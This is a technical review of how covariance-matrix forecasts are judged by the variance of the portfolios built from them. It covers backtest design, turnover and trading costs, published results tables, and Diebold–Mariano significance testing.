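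The correct covariance matrix is guaranteed to do best only when portfolios are compared by variance. Voev (2009), in *On the Economic Evaluation of Volatility Forecasts*, points out that many studies rank portfolios by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average excess return divided by the volatility. The average excess return depends on how the assumed expected returns turned out, so a lucky guess about them can make a poor covariance forecast look good.

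### Measuring the variance from portfolio returns

The theorem concerns the true variance of a portfolio, w′Σw, which is as unobservable as Σ. The return on the portfolio is observable, however, and its square can stand in for the variance. Let r be the vector of returns for a day and m the vector of true expected returns. If the investor fixed w before the day began, then

E[(w′r)²] = w′Σw + (w′m)².

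The squared return therefore overestimates the variance, on average, by the square of the portfolio's expected return. For a portfolio with an expected return of 5% a year and a volatility of 20%, the excess is about 0.025% of the variance in daily data, 0.5% in monthly data and 6% in annual data. With daily returns, the average squared return is a practically unbiased estimate of the average variance, so the researcher needs no separate proxy for the covariance matrix.

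A portfolio's squared return is an unbiased but noisy measure of its variance. It equals w′(rr′)w, the outer-product proxy applied to one portfolio, so it has the same kind of noise. If returns are normal and volatility is constant, the average squared return over a year of 252 trading days has a standard error of about 9% of the variance. Two portfolios of the same assets share much of this noise, so significance tests compare their returns day by day. Patton and Sheppard also recommend replacing the squared return with the portfolio's realized volatility, computed from intraday returns.

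Many studies instead compute the sample variance of the portfolio's returns over the whole test period. Voev proves that this can favour the wrong forecast even with unlimited data, because as the period grows the sample variance approaches

E[w′Σw] + Var[w′m].

The second term is the variation over time in the portfolio's expected return. It can be positive even when the assets' expected returns are constant, because the weights change. In that case, the term is zero for an investor whose covariance forecast never changes, but it adds to the portfolio variance of an investor who responds quickly to the market. Voev infers that studies of this type have probably understated the value of forecasts based on high-frequency returns, which tend to move the weights more.

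A rough calculation suggests that the penalty is small when expected returns are constant. If a portfolio holds only two assets, their expected returns differ by five percentage points a year, and the weight on one has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, then the portfolio's expected return has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points a year. In monthly data, this adds about 0.13% to the variance of a portfolio with a volatility of 20%. Larger long and short positions or partly predictable returns would increase the penalty, and Voev's simulations suggest that it can be substantial.

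When expected returns are constant, a simple remedy is to subtract each asset's average return before forming the portfolio, so that the score uses w′(r − r̄). Harris and Nguyen (2011), in *Long Memory Conditional Volatility and Asset Allocation*, credit Engle and Colacito with showing that these adjusted returns give a consistent estimate of the true portfolio variance. The sample variance subtracts the portfolio's own average return instead, which does not have the same effect when the weights change. If expected returns change, the adjustment is incomplete. Voev advises going back to a realized measure of the covariance matrix in such cases and using it to calculate each portfolio's variance.

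### Volatility ratios and what they are worth

To express their results in economic terms, Engle and Colacito used volatility ratios. For each assumed μ, they divided the volatility of every portfolio by the lowest one and multiplied by 100. The choice of required return makes no difference, because doubling μ₀ doubles every weight and every volatility. Nor does the overall size of μ. With two assets, only the ratio of the two expected returns matters, and Harris and Nguyen describe a grid of 11 pairs,

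μ = (sin(πj/20), cos(πj/20)), for j = 0, 1, …, 10.

The expected return is zero for one asset at one end of the grid and zero for the other asset at the opposite end, and the two expected returns are equal at j = 5. Engle and Colacito also estimated the probability of each pair from the sample and used these probabilities as weights to obtain one summary result.

A ratio of 102.5 means that the portfolio is 2.5% more volatile than the best one with the same required return. An investor with the better matrix could enlarge every position by 2.5%, borrowing if necessary, and so require a 2.5% higher excess return at the same volatility, such as 10.25% instead of 10%.

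This reading depends on the assumed expected returns, μ, because the portfolio earns the required return on average only if μ is correct. The comparison also sets the best of the competing models, rather than the true covariance matrix, to 100. Rigter interprets a ratio of 102.516 as the gain from knowing the true matrix, but this understates the gain if the true matrix would have done better than the best model.

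Engle and Colacito applied the method to three sets of assets, which Harris and Nguyen list. The first paired futures on the S&P 500 share index with futures on ten-year US Treasury bonds, whose returns have a low correlation. The second paired the S&P 500 with the Dow Jones Industrial Average, whose returns are almost perfectly correlated. The third contained 34 international indices, 21 of stocks and 13 of bonds. According to Heeringa, Engle and Colacito found that correct dynamic correlations were worth about 6% of the required return, and that forecasting them well mattered most for highly correlated assets. On a required return of 10%, that is 0.6 percentage points a year.

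Rigter's student replication covers the S&P 500 and the Dow from February 1993 to July 2003, when their correlation was 0.94. It includes three dynamic models besides DCC. Diagonal BEKK directly updates the covariance matrix from its previous value and the latest outer product of returns. Orthogonal GARCH models uncorrelated combinations of the two returns, and asymmetric DCC lets correlation rise more when both indexes fall. The constant matrix is the sample covariance matrix for the whole period. Six of the 11 assumed pairs show the pattern.

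| Assumed returns (S&P 500, Dow) | Diagonal BEKK | DCC | Orthogonal GARCH | Asymmetric DCC | Constant matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00, 0 | 100.5 | 101.6 | 100.9 | 101.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.89, 0.45 | 100.0 | 100.6 | 100.0 | 100.5 | 102.5 |
| 0.81, 0.59 | 100.0 | 100.4 | 101.8 | 101.0 | 105.9 |
| 0.71, 0.71 | 100.0 | 100.3 | 101.2 | 100.2 | 100.0 |
| 0.59, 0.81 | 100.0 | 100.6 | 100.8 | 100.4 | 104.8 |
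| 0, 1.00 | 100.0 | 100.8 | 102.5 | 101.8 | 102.1 |

Diagonal BEKK had the lowest volatility for seven of the 11 pairs and was never more than 0.54% above the lowest. For the pair closest to the actual average returns, (0.59, 0.81), using the constant matrix lost the investor 4.8% of the required return. The constant matrix is a demanding benchmark because it was estimated with hindsight. Among portfolios with fixed weights, the one it produces has the lowest sample variance for the period, so a dynamic model can beat it only by changing the weights at the right times. Rigter also gave the dynamic models some hindsight by estimating their parameters on the same years.

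With equal expected returns, which is the minimum-variance case, the constant matrix almost tied with the best model, at 100.05. That comparison alone would have shown almost no benefit from dynamic models for this pair of assets. The likely reason is the same as for forecast B at 4% and 5%. The two indices had nearly equal volatilities, so equal expected returns meant nearly equal return per unit of risk, and the correlation hardly affected the weights.

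### Hedging and index tracking

A hedging portfolio is a required-return portfolio in which μ is 1 for the asset being hedged and 0 for the others, and the required return μ₀ is 1. The constraint w′μ = μ₀ then fixes the holding of the hedged asset at 1, and the investor chooses the other positions to offset as much of its risk as possible. The best hedge sells short the combination of the other assets found by regressing the hedged asset's return on theirs. Since this is a special case of the theorem, the true covariance matrix gives the lowest variance for the hedged position.

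With assets 1 and 2 from the earlier example, the correct hedge for one unit of asset 1 is to sell 0.04/0.0625 = 0.64 units of asset 2, which reduces the volatility from 20% to 12%. An investor using forecast B sells 0.77 units and gets a volatility of 12.4%. Forecast C greatly overstates the risk of asset 2, so an investor using it sells only 0.16 units and gets 17.0%. These results are in the 5%, 0% row of the table. C is much worse than B for hedging, although it did no harm in the minimum-variance portfolio.

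In index tracking, an investor holds a portfolio of stocks whose return should stay close to that of an index. The tracking error is the difference between the two returns, and Chan and colleagues had already judged their forecasts partly on its volatility. If the portfolio is fully invested, its weights sum to one, so the tracking error is the weighted sum of the differences between each stock's return and the index return. The portfolio that minimises the variance of the tracking error is therefore the minimum-variance portfolio for the covariance matrix of these differences, and the proof for fully invested portfolios applies directly.

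Patton and Sheppard add the condition that all the assets, including the index, have the same expected return. They do so because the usual score is the mean squared tracking error, which equals the variance of the tracking error plus the square of its expected value, and the true covariance matrix minimises only the variance. If the stocks have different expected returns, a wrong forecast might happen to choose a portfolio whose expected return is closer to that of the index, and so achieve a lower total. Under the condition, a fully invested portfolio has an expected tracking error of zero, so only the variance remains. In daily data the squared expected value is usually small even without the condition.

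### Comparing two wrong forecasts

The theorem applies to a pair of covariance estimates only when one of them is the true matrix. *Multivariate Volatility Forecast Evaluation* summarises it more broadly, as saying that the more accurate of two estimates gives the portfolio with the lower variance. When both forecasts are wrong, their order can depend on μ. B does better than C when the assumed returns are 4% and 5%, and far worse when they are equal.

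The same thing happens with real data. Harris and Nguyen applied the method to returns from 1988 to 2009, using Engle and Colacito's three sets of assets and 29 stocks from the Dow. They studied long memory, the tendency of changes in volatility to fade more slowly than standard models allow. One of their models, long-memory EWMA, averages several exponentially smoothed covariance matrices, in which the weights on old returns decay at different rates. Another, long-memory EWMA-DCC, forecasts each asset's volatility with the same kind of averaging but forecasts the correlations with DCC.

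For the 34 international indices, long-memory EWMA gave the minimum-variance portfolio with the lowest volatility. When Harris and Nguyen hedged each index with the other 33, long-memory EWMA-DCC was the best model for 33 of the 34. It was also best in 24 of the 29 hedging comparisons for the Dow stocks, where long-memory EWMA did worse than even a constant matrix. To choose between the two models, an investor would have needed to know whether the forecasts were for hedging or for a minimum-variance portfolio.

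If one forecast gives a lower variance than another, and the difference is too large to be chance, the theorem implies that the forecast with the higher variance is not the true matrix, though the other may also be wrong. If the order changes with μ, and both differences are too large to be chance, neither forecast can be correct.

More than one forecast can achieve the lowest variance, since different matrices can produce the same weights. Trying more assumed vectors of expected returns helps to separate them. A forecast that produced the same weights as the true matrix Σ for every μ would have to equal Σ or a multiple of it. With two assets, a grid of 11 pairs covers the positive expected returns, the only ones Engle and Colacito suggested using. With 34 assets, Harris and Nguyen found far too many possible vectors to try, so they used only the minimum-variance and hedging portfolios. Barendse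 and Patton (2020), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter*, have since developed tests that compare two forecasts over a continuous range of such choices.

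## Setting up the portfolio backtest

In a backtest, the researcher makes a forecast on each of a series of past dates using only the data available at the time, builds a portfolio from it, and records the portfolio's returns over a fixed holding period. The assets, dates and limits on holdings must be the same for all forecasters, because the true covariance matrix is sure to give the lowest variance only if all the portfolios are chosen from the same set. The researcher also has to keep later information out of the forecasts, because even a little of it can make a poor forecaster look like the best one.

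Many recent studies follow the design of *Large Dynamic Covariance Matrices* (Engle, Ledoit and Wolf, 2019). The paper compared forecasting methods on American stocks from 1986 to 2015, in universes of 100, 500 and 1,000 stocks.

### Choosing the assets without hindsight

The list of assets on each date should be one that an investor could have drawn up that day. Engle and colleagues take the largest stocks by market value on each date, so the list changes slowly. Ammon and Heinz use the historical membership lists of the S&P 500.

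Boulet started with 700 stocks that had belonged to the S&P 500 at some time between 2004 and 2020, and kept the 400 with prices for the whole period. No investor in 2009, when the test began, could have known which companies would last until 2020. Leaving out those that failed or disappeared in mergers probably lowers the measured risk of every portfolio. It can also change the ranking of the forecasters, if one's portfolios would have held more of the failures than another's. A list of stocks that never changes in ten years is a clear sign of this mistake.

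A milder form of look-ahead bias is almost standard. Engle and colleagues keep only stocks with complete returns for the past 1,250 trading days and the next 21, and admit that no real investor could apply the second condition. Ammon and Heinz do the same. Few large companies are delisted in any given month, so the effect is probably small, but a stricter backtest would include the ones that are and record their final returns.

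Once a bidder has offered a fixed price for a company, its share price barely moves, so a minimum-variance optimiser will give the stock a large weight. Ammon and Heinz therefore exclude any stock whose volatility in the previous month was below 0.5%. Engle and colleagues also drop the less traded stock in any pair with a past correlation above 0.95, since an optimiser might otherwise take huge opposite positions in two nearly identical shares. Both filters use only past data.

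Data cleaning can reintroduce hindsight into the backtest. Ammon and Heinz treat daily returns above 400% or below −85% as likely misprints and replace them with values interpolated from the days before and after. The lower limit could also erase a real collapse, so each replaced loss is worth checking against the company's history.

### The estimation window

The estimation window must be long enough to estimate the matrix, but most of it should still describe the current market. Engle and colleagues use 1,250 trading days, or about five years. They would trust the plain sample matrix only with about 100 observations per asset, or nearly 400 years of daily returns for 1,000 stocks. Shrinkage makes much shorter windows usable. *Mens* (2026) uses 252 days for 200 stocks, and *High-Dimensional Dynamic Covariance Models with Random Forests* (2025) uses only 100 days.

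Ammon and Heinz use a ten-year window because their volatility models treat each month as one observation, so even ten years gives only 120. When they tried 15 years, the volatility of their best portfolio rose from 9.13% to 9.94%. They attribute the rise to the later start of the test, which left out the calm years from 1990 to 1994. That seems to explain only part of it. Their results for five-year subperiods imply that the ten-year window gave about 9.4% from 1995 onwards, which leaves roughly half a percentage point unexplained. The longer window may have caused the rest, although it also changed the set of eligible stocks.

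Tuning constants must also come from past data. *Covariance Matrix Estimation for Positively Correlated Assets* (Liu and Liu, 2025) proposes an estimator that rotates the eigenvectors of the sample correlation matrix until each passes a threshold. Liu and Liu set the threshold at 0.25 on empirical grounds and recommend 0.15 to 0.35 because that range worked best in the same test. Their method also did well at 0.05, so tuning cannot explain the whole gain, but may have inflated it.

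Ranco (2026), in *Do econophysics-inspired inputs improve neural covariance forecasting?*, describes a simple way to find leaks. He replaced all the data from the first test day onwards with absurd values and trained the first set of models again. The models were identical to the last bit, so nothing from the test period had reached them. Hindsight can still enter in other ways, such as through the choice of stocks. Ranco used 29 stocks that had belonged to the Dow Jones index at some point in the sample, so the test included any company that joined partway through even before it had joined.

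### Matching the forecast to the holding period

An investor who holds a portfolio for a month needs a forecast of the month's covariance matrix. If daily returns are uncorrelated over time, this forecast is the sum of the daily covariance forecasts for the month's 21 trading days. Boulet instead uses the first day's forecast for the whole month, "for the sake of simplicity".

The shortcut matters because a volatility model expects today's conditions to fade. In the simplest GARCH model, the variance forecast for day l is

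σ̄² + φˡ⁻¹(σ₁² − σ̄²),

where σ₁² is the forecast for the first day, σ̄² is the long-run variance and φ measures persistence. Engle and colleagues set φ at 0.95 in their simulations. Averaged over 21 days, the gap between the forecast and the long-run level is then

(1 − 0.95²¹) / (21 × 0.05) = 0.63

times the gap on the first day.

Suppose two uncorrelated stocks both have a long-run variance of 0.04, but the first has just had a shock, so its variance forecast is 0.08 for tomorrow and averages 0.065 over the month. The minimum-variance portfolio has 33% in this stock under the one-day forecast and 38% under the monthly forecast. If the investor holds the portfolio for a month, using the one-day forecast raises its variance by less than 1%. But an investor who starts with equal weights has to trade 0.33 of the portfolio's value instead of 0.24, about 40% more, and will have to reverse most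 of that trade as the shock fades.

De Nard and colleagues (2021), in *Portfolio Selection in Large Dimensions*, propose to fix this by forecasting each day of the holding period and averaging the forecasts. Ammon and Heinz tried something similar for correlations, replacing a monthly correlation model with daily DCC forecasts aggregated over 21 days. The volatility of their best portfolio stayed at 9.13%, while its monthly turnover fell by a fifth, from 3.16 to 2.52. They suggest that turnover fell because forecasts further ahead move towards the long-run correlations and so vary less from month to month. However, they changed the correlation model as well as the horizon, so the longer horizon may not account for the whole reduction.

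When a portfolio built from a one-day covariance forecast is held for longer than a day, a smooth model can beat a responsive one even if it is no better at predicting tomorrow's covariances. If the ranking reverses when the test is repeated with a one-day holding period, the mismatch between the forecast horizon and the original holding period is a likely cause.

### The portfolio rule

Backtests usually set portfolio weights with the minimum-variance formula and allow short sales. If H is the forecast covariance matrix and 1 is a vector of ones, solving Hx = 1 for x and dividing x by the sum of its entries is numerically safer than inverting H.

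Turnover limits are harder to apply fairly than fixed caps on the weights. Ranco allows no more than 0.6 of the portfolio's value to be traded in a day, starting from the weights the investor already holds. Those weights depend on earlier forecasts, so two forecasters may be choosing from different sets of portfolios on the same day, and the true matrix is no longer strictly guaranteed to do best. A backtest without turnover limits is therefore a cleaner test of the forecasts, although adding the limits brings it closer to what an investor would do.

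Extreme weights are the main warning sign at this step. Gross exposure, the sum of the absolute weights, is 1 for a portfolio without short positions. In Ammon and Heinz's best unrestricted portfolio it averages 4.55, or $278 long and $178 short for every $100 invested. Their other minimum-variance portfolios with short sales have similar exposures, so high exposure alone does not distinguish a good forecast from a bad one. A sudden jump in exposure usually means the covariance matrix has become nearly singular.

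The condition number, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, can reveal problems earlier, but it doesn't replace the portfolio result. In Liu and Liu's test with 654 assets, a nonlinear shrinkage estimator had an average condition number of 145 million, compared with 38,400 for a simple linear one, yet its portfolio had about 13% lower variance. A few extreme months probably account for most of the 145 million average.

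### Rebalancing and weight drift

Engle and colleagues rebalance every 21 trading days, to keep turnover reasonable, and hold the number of shares fixed in between. The weights then drift as prices move. If asset i has weight wᵢ and returns rᵢ, its weight at the end of the period is

wᵢ(1 + rᵢ) / (1 + w′r).

If a portfolio holds equal amounts of two assets, and one rises 10% while the other is unchanged, the weights drift to 52.4% and 47.6%. Restoring equal weights requires turnover of 4.8%. A researcher who compares only the target weights, which are 50% in both months, will record no trading.

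Boulet keeps the weights constant for the whole 21 days, which in practice requires small trades every day. Ranco found that restoring equal weights among his 29 stocks every day required a turnover of 0.006 a day, or about 1.5 a year. Portfolios with large short positions would need more.

The definition of turnover also varies. Ammon and Heinz report half the sum of absolute weight changes, so their turnover figures are doubled here. Multiplying the halved figure by a cost per unit traded would give only half the trading cost.

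Daily rebalancing can be expensive. In Ranco's test, the portfolio with the lowest volatility, 8.50%, used a model that forecasts each stock's volatility from its averages over the past day, week and month. The portfolio's turnover was 0.218 a day, which costs about 5.5% a year at ten basis points (0.10%) per unit traded.

The choice of monthly rebalancing day is arbitrary, but it can affect the results a good deal if a crash falls just before or after that day. Rerunning the backtest from several starting days takes little effort and shows whether a forecaster's lead is due to a lucky choice of day.

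### Simple benchmarks

Nearly every study includes the equally weighted portfolio. In *Can Volatility Solve the Naive Portfolio Puzzle?*, Curran, O'Sullivan and Zalla (2020) give three reasons for including it: it needs no estimates, real investors use such rules, and it had often beaten optimised portfolios. They report that in a well-known 2009 study, the minimum-variance portfolio significantly outperformed equal weights in only one of seven datasets.

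Equal weights are too easy to beat as a benchmark for variance when there are hundreds of stocks. In Engle and colleagues' test with 1,000 stocks, the equal-weighted portfolio had a volatility of 19.04%, compared with 14.86% for the worst forecaster. Failure to beat equal weights by a wide margin suggests a programming error or a singular matrix, but beating them is weak evidence of forecasting skill.

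A better benchmark is a static covariance matrix with good shrinkage, because a dynamic model has to beat it to justify its extra complexity. For Ammon and Heinz's stocks, the portfolio built from such a matrix had a volatility of 11.44%, compared with 18.56% for equal weights and 9.13% for the best dynamic model.

*Fragility of Minimum-Variance Portfolios* (2026) uses the inverse-variance portfolio as a baseline for turnover. This portfolio weights each asset by one over its variance and ignores correlations. It trades little by construction, so its low turnover doesn't indicate a good forecast. The extra turnover of a full minimum-variance portfolio can be read as the trading added by using correlations.

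Increasing the number of assets provides another check. The largest 500 stocks are among the largest 1,000, so the lowest achievable variance can't rise when the universe grows from 500 to 1,000. If a forecaster's portfolio becomes more volatile with the larger universe, estimation error has outweighed the extra diversification.

### Why standard deviation should decide

The main outcome measure is the out-of-sample standard deviation of the portfolio's daily returns, multiplied by √252 to annualize it. Engle and colleagues also report the average return and the information ratio (here, the average return divided by the standard deviation), but treat both as secondary because the minimum-variance portfolio is chosen only to minimize variance.

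An equally good reason to compare portfolios by standard deviation is that it can be estimated more precisely than average return. In a 30-year test with 500 stocks, the best forecaster's portfolio had an average return of 13.38% a year and a standard deviation of 9.64%. The standard error of that average is 9.64/√30, or about 1.8 percentage points. The standard error of the standard deviation would be about 0.08 points if returns were normal and volatility constant. Fat tails and changing volatility make the true figure larger, but it is still far below 1.8.

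Ratios of return to risk are noisy because average returns are noisy. With 100 stocks, the portfolios from Engle and colleagues' two best models had almost the same standard deviation, 13.17% and 13.20%, but information ratios of 0.76 and 0.86. The second ratio was higher because the stocks in that portfolio happened to earn 1.4 percentage points more a year, which neither model was designed to predict.

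Over short periods, the Sharpe ratio can be highest for the covariance forecaster that is worst at reducing risk. In Ranco's 231-day test, the most volatile of the eight minimum-variance portfolios had the highest Sharpe ratio, 1.57 after costs, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 3.72.

Researchers sometimes switch to another measure when their model does poorly on standard deviation. *Dynamic Conditional SKEPTIC* (2025) describes the slightly higher standard deviation of its proposed portfolios as "compensated by a substantially higher return". The higher return might please an investor, but it isn't evidence of a better covariance forecast. Choosing the measure before running the test removes the temptation to switch.

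Engle and colleagues use the information ratio as their main measure for portfolios that also rely on a forecast of returns, because errors in that forecast leave the portfolios with different expected returns. This makes sense for judging a whole investment strategy, but variance is still the better measure of the covariance forecast alone, by the theorem about required-return portfolios.

A single standard deviation computed over a long test gives turbulent years heavy weight. A month with twice the usual volatility contributes four times as much to the variance, so a model can rank first because it did well in one crisis. Ammon and Heinz split their 35 years into seven subperiods, and their best model had the lowest volatility, or tied for it, in all seven. Its lead over the best model that did not pool stocks was zero in 1990–1994 and 14.7% in 2005–2009, which includes the financial crisis.

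### Results with up to 1,000 stocks

Engle and colleagues tested whether DCC could work with very large numbers of stocks. The difficulty is estimating its long-run correlation matrix, which has 499,500 separate correlations for 1,000 stocks. They estimated this matrix in several ways and formed 360 monthly portfolios from each forecaster. The table gives annual volatilities in per cent.

| Forecaster | 100 stocks | 500 stocks | 1,000 stocks |
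|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 21.56 | 19.53 | 19.04 |
| RiskMetrics 2006 | 14.69 | 12.60 | 14.86 |
| DCC, sample correlations | 13.36 | 10.57 | 10.59 |
| DCC, linear shrinkage towards equal correlations | 13.27 | 10.16 | 8.55 |
| Constant correlations, nonlinear shrinkage | 13.20 | 9.74 | 8.13 |
| DCC, nonlinear shrinkage | 13.17 | 9.64 | 8.02 |

DCC with nonlinear shrinkage had the lowest volatility in every universe, and its lead over DCC with sample correlations was always statistically significant. Most of the gain came from a better estimate of the long-run correlations. With 1,000 stocks, shrinkage reduced the volatility of the DCC portfolio by 2.57 percentage points, while letting the correlations change over time reduced the volatility of a portfolio that already used shrinkage by only 0.11 points.

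Two forecasters fail the check on the number of assets. When the universe grew from 500 to 1,000 stocks, the portfolio built with RiskMetrics 2006, a newer version of the exponential smoothing system, became much more volatile, and the portfolio built with DCC with sample correlations did not improve.

Engle and colleagues did not report turnover. Moura, Santos and Ruiz (2019) did, in *Comparing Forecasts of Extremely Large Conditional Covariance Matrices*, which applies the same design to 505 months from December 1974 to December 2016. They tested DCC with nonlinear shrinkage against a Wishart stochastic volatility model, which treats the inverse of the covariance matrix as an unobserved random process and uses a single parameter to control how fast it moves. The table shows their monthly volatilities converted to annual ones, and turnover per month.

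| Forecaster | 100 stocks: volatility, turnover | 500 stocks: volatility, turnover | 1,000 stocks: volatility, turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample matrix | 11.9%, 0.63 | 9.3%, 1.78 | 11.4%, 5.97 |
| RiskMetrics 2006 | 12.8%, 2.80 | 10.8%, 3.71 | 12.7%, 7.30 |
| DCC, nonlinear shrinkage | 11.3%, 2.23 | 7.8%, 2.41 | 6.6%, 2.15 |
| Wishart model | 11.4%, 0.75 | 8.5%, 0.38 | 7.8%, 0.26 |

DCC again had the lowest volatility in every universe, but with 1,000 stocks it traded more than eight times as much as the Wishart model. Moura and colleagues attribute the difference in trading to how slowly the Wishart model's correlations change. Those correlations are also low, with a median of about 0.1 in the test with 500 stocks, compared with about 0.3 for the other forecasters. If the other forecasters' correlations are more accurate, the Wishart correlations would score badly on an element-wise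 loss, even though they produced the second-best portfolios.

Moura and colleagues then subtracted trading costs of ten basis points per unit traded and ranked the forecasters by Sharpe ratio, without deducting the risk-free rate. With 1,000 stocks, the monthly ratios before costs were almost equal, at 0.56 for DCC and 0.57 for the Wishart model. After costs they were 0.44 and 0.56. Moura and colleagues attribute the Wishart model's advantage to lower turnover, but luck may have contributed just as much. Its portfolio returned an average of 1.28% a month before costs, compared with 1.06% for DCC, a difference that neither model was designed to produce. Had both earned 1.06%, the ratios after costs would have been about 0.46 for the Wishart model and 0.44 for DCC. On this measure, the Wishart model's savings in trading costs and DCC's lower risk roughly cancel.

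Two features of the design make the turnover figures uncertain. First, Moura and colleagues compare only target weights, so their formula misses drift. In Ammon and Heinz's larger test, the equal-weight portfolio had a true turnover of about 0.08 a month, all from drift and changes in the list of stocks. Omitting that much hardly affects a turnover of 2.15 but matters for one of 0.26. Second, the monthly weights come from one-day forecasts, which probably exaggerates the trading that DCC needs.

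### When lower variance is worth the trading costs

Researchers usually subtract costs with the formula

net return = (1 − c × turnover)(1 + w′r) − 1,

where c is the cost per unit traded. Costs reduce the average return but hardly change the standard deviation. In Moura and colleagues' test with 1,000 stocks, DCC's monthly figure went from 1.91% to 1.92%. A ranking by volatility therefore ignores costs almost completely, and the researcher needs another way to bring them in.

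One way is to convert variance into an equivalent return. An investor with risk aversion γ values a portfolio at its expected return minus γ/2 times its variance. Suppose forecaster X gives a volatility of 10.0% and an annual turnover of 24, while forecaster Y gives 10.3% and 6. Their variances are 0.0100 and 0.0106. With a risk aversion of 5, X's lower variance is worth

2.5 × (0.010609 − 0.010000) = 0.0015,

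or about 0.15% a year. X also trades 18 units more, which costs 1.8% a year at ten basis points. Ignoring costs, X is the better forecaster. For this investor, Y is much the better choice.

The cost at which the two are equally good does not depend on any estimate of average returns, as long as the investor expects the same return before costs from both portfolios. It is

c* = (γ/2)(σ_Y² − σ_X²) / (turnover_X − turnover_Y),

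which here is 0.85 basis points. At ten basis points, X would be worth choosing only for an investor with a risk aversion of about 59.

The same calculation applies to the published results. In each row below, the first forecaster's portfolio has lower volatility and the second's has lower turnover. Turnover is annual, and risk aversion is 5.

| Comparison | Volatilities | Turnovers | Value of lower variance | Extra cost at 10 basis points | Break-even cost (basis points) |
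|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCC and Wishart, 100 stocks | 11.3%, 11.4% | 26.8, 9.0 | 0.04% | 1.8% | 0.2 |
| DCC and Wishart, 500 stocks | 7.8%, 8.5% | 28.9, 4.6 | 0.30% | 2.4% | 1.2 |
| DCC and Wishart, 1,000 stocks | 6.6%, 7.8% | 25.8, 3.1 | 0.44% | 2.3% | 1.9 |
| Ammon and Heinz's best model and static shrinkage | 9.1%, 11.4% | 37.9, 7.0 | 1.19% | 3.1% | 3.8 |
| The same pair without short sales | 9.6%, 13.1% | 10.3, 1.2 | 1.97% | 0.9% | 22 |

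With trading costs of ten basis points, the forecaster whose portfolio has the lower variance loses in every comparison that allows short sales. Even for Ammon and Heinz's best model, whose portfolio's volatility is more than two percentage points below that of the static matrix, the reduction does not make up for the trading costs. When short sales are not allowed, the reduction outweighs the costs because it is larger and the model trades far less.

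Ten basis points is a reasonable trading cost for large American stocks today, but it is too low for the early years of the backtest. Moura and colleagues quote an estimate that the cost of trading American stocks fell from 146 basis points in 1980 to 11 in 2006. They apply ten basis points to the whole period since 1974, which greatly understates what DCC would have cost in the early years. At the 1980 level, a turnover of 2.15 a month would have cost more than 3% of the portfolio every month.

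Turnover also depends on how the investor uses a forecast, so a forecast that leads to heavy trading may still be useful. Ammon and Heinz repeated their test with turnover capped at 0.6 a month, gross exposure at 1.6 and each position at 5% of the portfolio. Their best model's volatility rose from 9.13% to 10.22%, while its annual turnover fell from 37.9 to 7.2. For an investor with a risk aversion of 5, the extra variance is equivalent to losing about 0.5% of return a year, while the reduced trading saves about 3.1% a year at a trading cost of ten basis points. Under the same limits, the static matrix gave a volatility of 12.01%, and the benefit of the dynamic model's lower volatility now outweighed the cost of its extra trading at any rate below about 20 basis points.

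## Testing whether one forecaster is really better

In Engle, Ledoit and Wolf's 30-year test with 100 stocks, the portfolios from the two best forecasters had volatilities of 13.17% and 13.20%. Slightly different returns could easily have reversed the order. A significance test compares the gap between two portfolios' volatilities with the gaps that chance alone tends to produce.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

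The usual test bears the names of the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano, who proposed it in 1995 for forecasts of any kind. Patton and Sheppard apply it to minimum-variance portfolios. If forecasters A and B choose the weights w_A and w_B for day t, the difference between their squared returns is

dₜ = (w_B′rₜ)² − (w_A′rₜ)².

The null hypothesis is that the expected value of dₜ is zero. The test statistic is

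DM = d̄ / √(V̂/T),

where d̄ is the average difference over T days and V̂ estimates the variance of √T d̄. In large samples, the statistic is approximately standard normal under the null hypothesis. A value above 1.96 therefore favours A at the 5% level, and a value below −1.96 favours B.

If the daily differences were independent, V̂ would simply be their sample variance. But a forecaster who holds too much in bank stocks today will probably still do so next week, so a bad month for banks produces a run of differences with the same sign. The Newey–West estimator allows for this by adding autocovariances:

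V̂ = γ₀ + 2 Σ (1 − j/(L + 1))γⱼ, for j = 1 to L.

Here γ₀ is the variance of the differences, and γⱼ is the covariance between differences j days apart. In their simulations, Patton and Sheppard set L to the cube root of T, which is 10 for 1,000 days. If the investor holds each portfolio for 21 days, a mistake in the weights lasts about that long, so it makes sense to try a longer L too.

The test also requires V̂ to converge as the sample grows. Since dₜ is quadratic in returns, this requires returns to have finite fourth moments. Patton and Sheppard report that a test based on squared forecast errors, with squared daily returns as the proxy, requires more than eight moments. Stock returns have fat tails, so moments that high may not exist, and the portfolio test's weaker requirement is more likely to hold.

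Expected returns distort the comparison because a squared return overstates the variance, on average, by the square of the expected return. Suppose two portfolios both have a volatility of 10% a year, but one has an expected return of 8% a year and the other 5%. Their expected squared returns differ by about 0.15% in daily data, which is negligible, but by 3.3% in monthly data, as if their volatilities differed by about 1.6% in relative terms. Subtracting each asset's average return first removes most of this distortion if expected returns are constant.

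### Keeping turbulent days from dominating

Suppose volatility is three times as high on one day in ten as on the others. Those volatile days account for half of the total variance but for 90% of the sampling variance of d̄, which depends on the fourth power of volatility. If A's variance is lower than B's by the same percentage every day, 1,000 such days give about as much information as 360 days of constant volatility.

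Engle and Colacito's solution was to scale each day's difference by the risk expected for that day. In the form that Rigter gives, the scaled difference is

dₜ × √(2(μ′H_A⁻¹μ)(μ′H_B⁻¹μ)),

where μ is the vector of assumed expected returns divided by the required return. The forecast variance of A's portfolio is 1/(μ′H_A⁻¹μ), and the same holds for B. The formula therefore divides dₜ by the product of the two forecast volatilities and multiplies it by √2, which has no effect on the test statistic. In the example, accurate forecasts would make every day count equally, and the test would recover the information in all 1,000 days.

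Scaling does not put the true covariance matrix at a disadvantage, because the portfolio built from it has the lowest expected variance each day, and multiplying by a positive number fixed in advance cannot change that. When both forecasts are wrong, however, the scaled and unscaled tests can disagree. A forecaster who does slightly better on calm days and much worse in crises may win the scaled test and lose the unscaled one. Underestimating risk on a particular day also increases that day's weight in the scaled test. Reporting both versions makes such cases visible.

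Engle and Colacito also tested many vectors of expected returns at once. For each day, they collected the differences for all the vectors and estimated a single common mean, which is zero if the two forecasters are equally good. If S is the covariance matrix of the average differences, the most efficient estimate weights them by

S⁻¹1 / (1′S⁻¹1),

which is the formula for the minimum-variance portfolio. It also has the same weakness. Neighbouring vectors produce nearly identical differences, so some weights can be extreme or negative.

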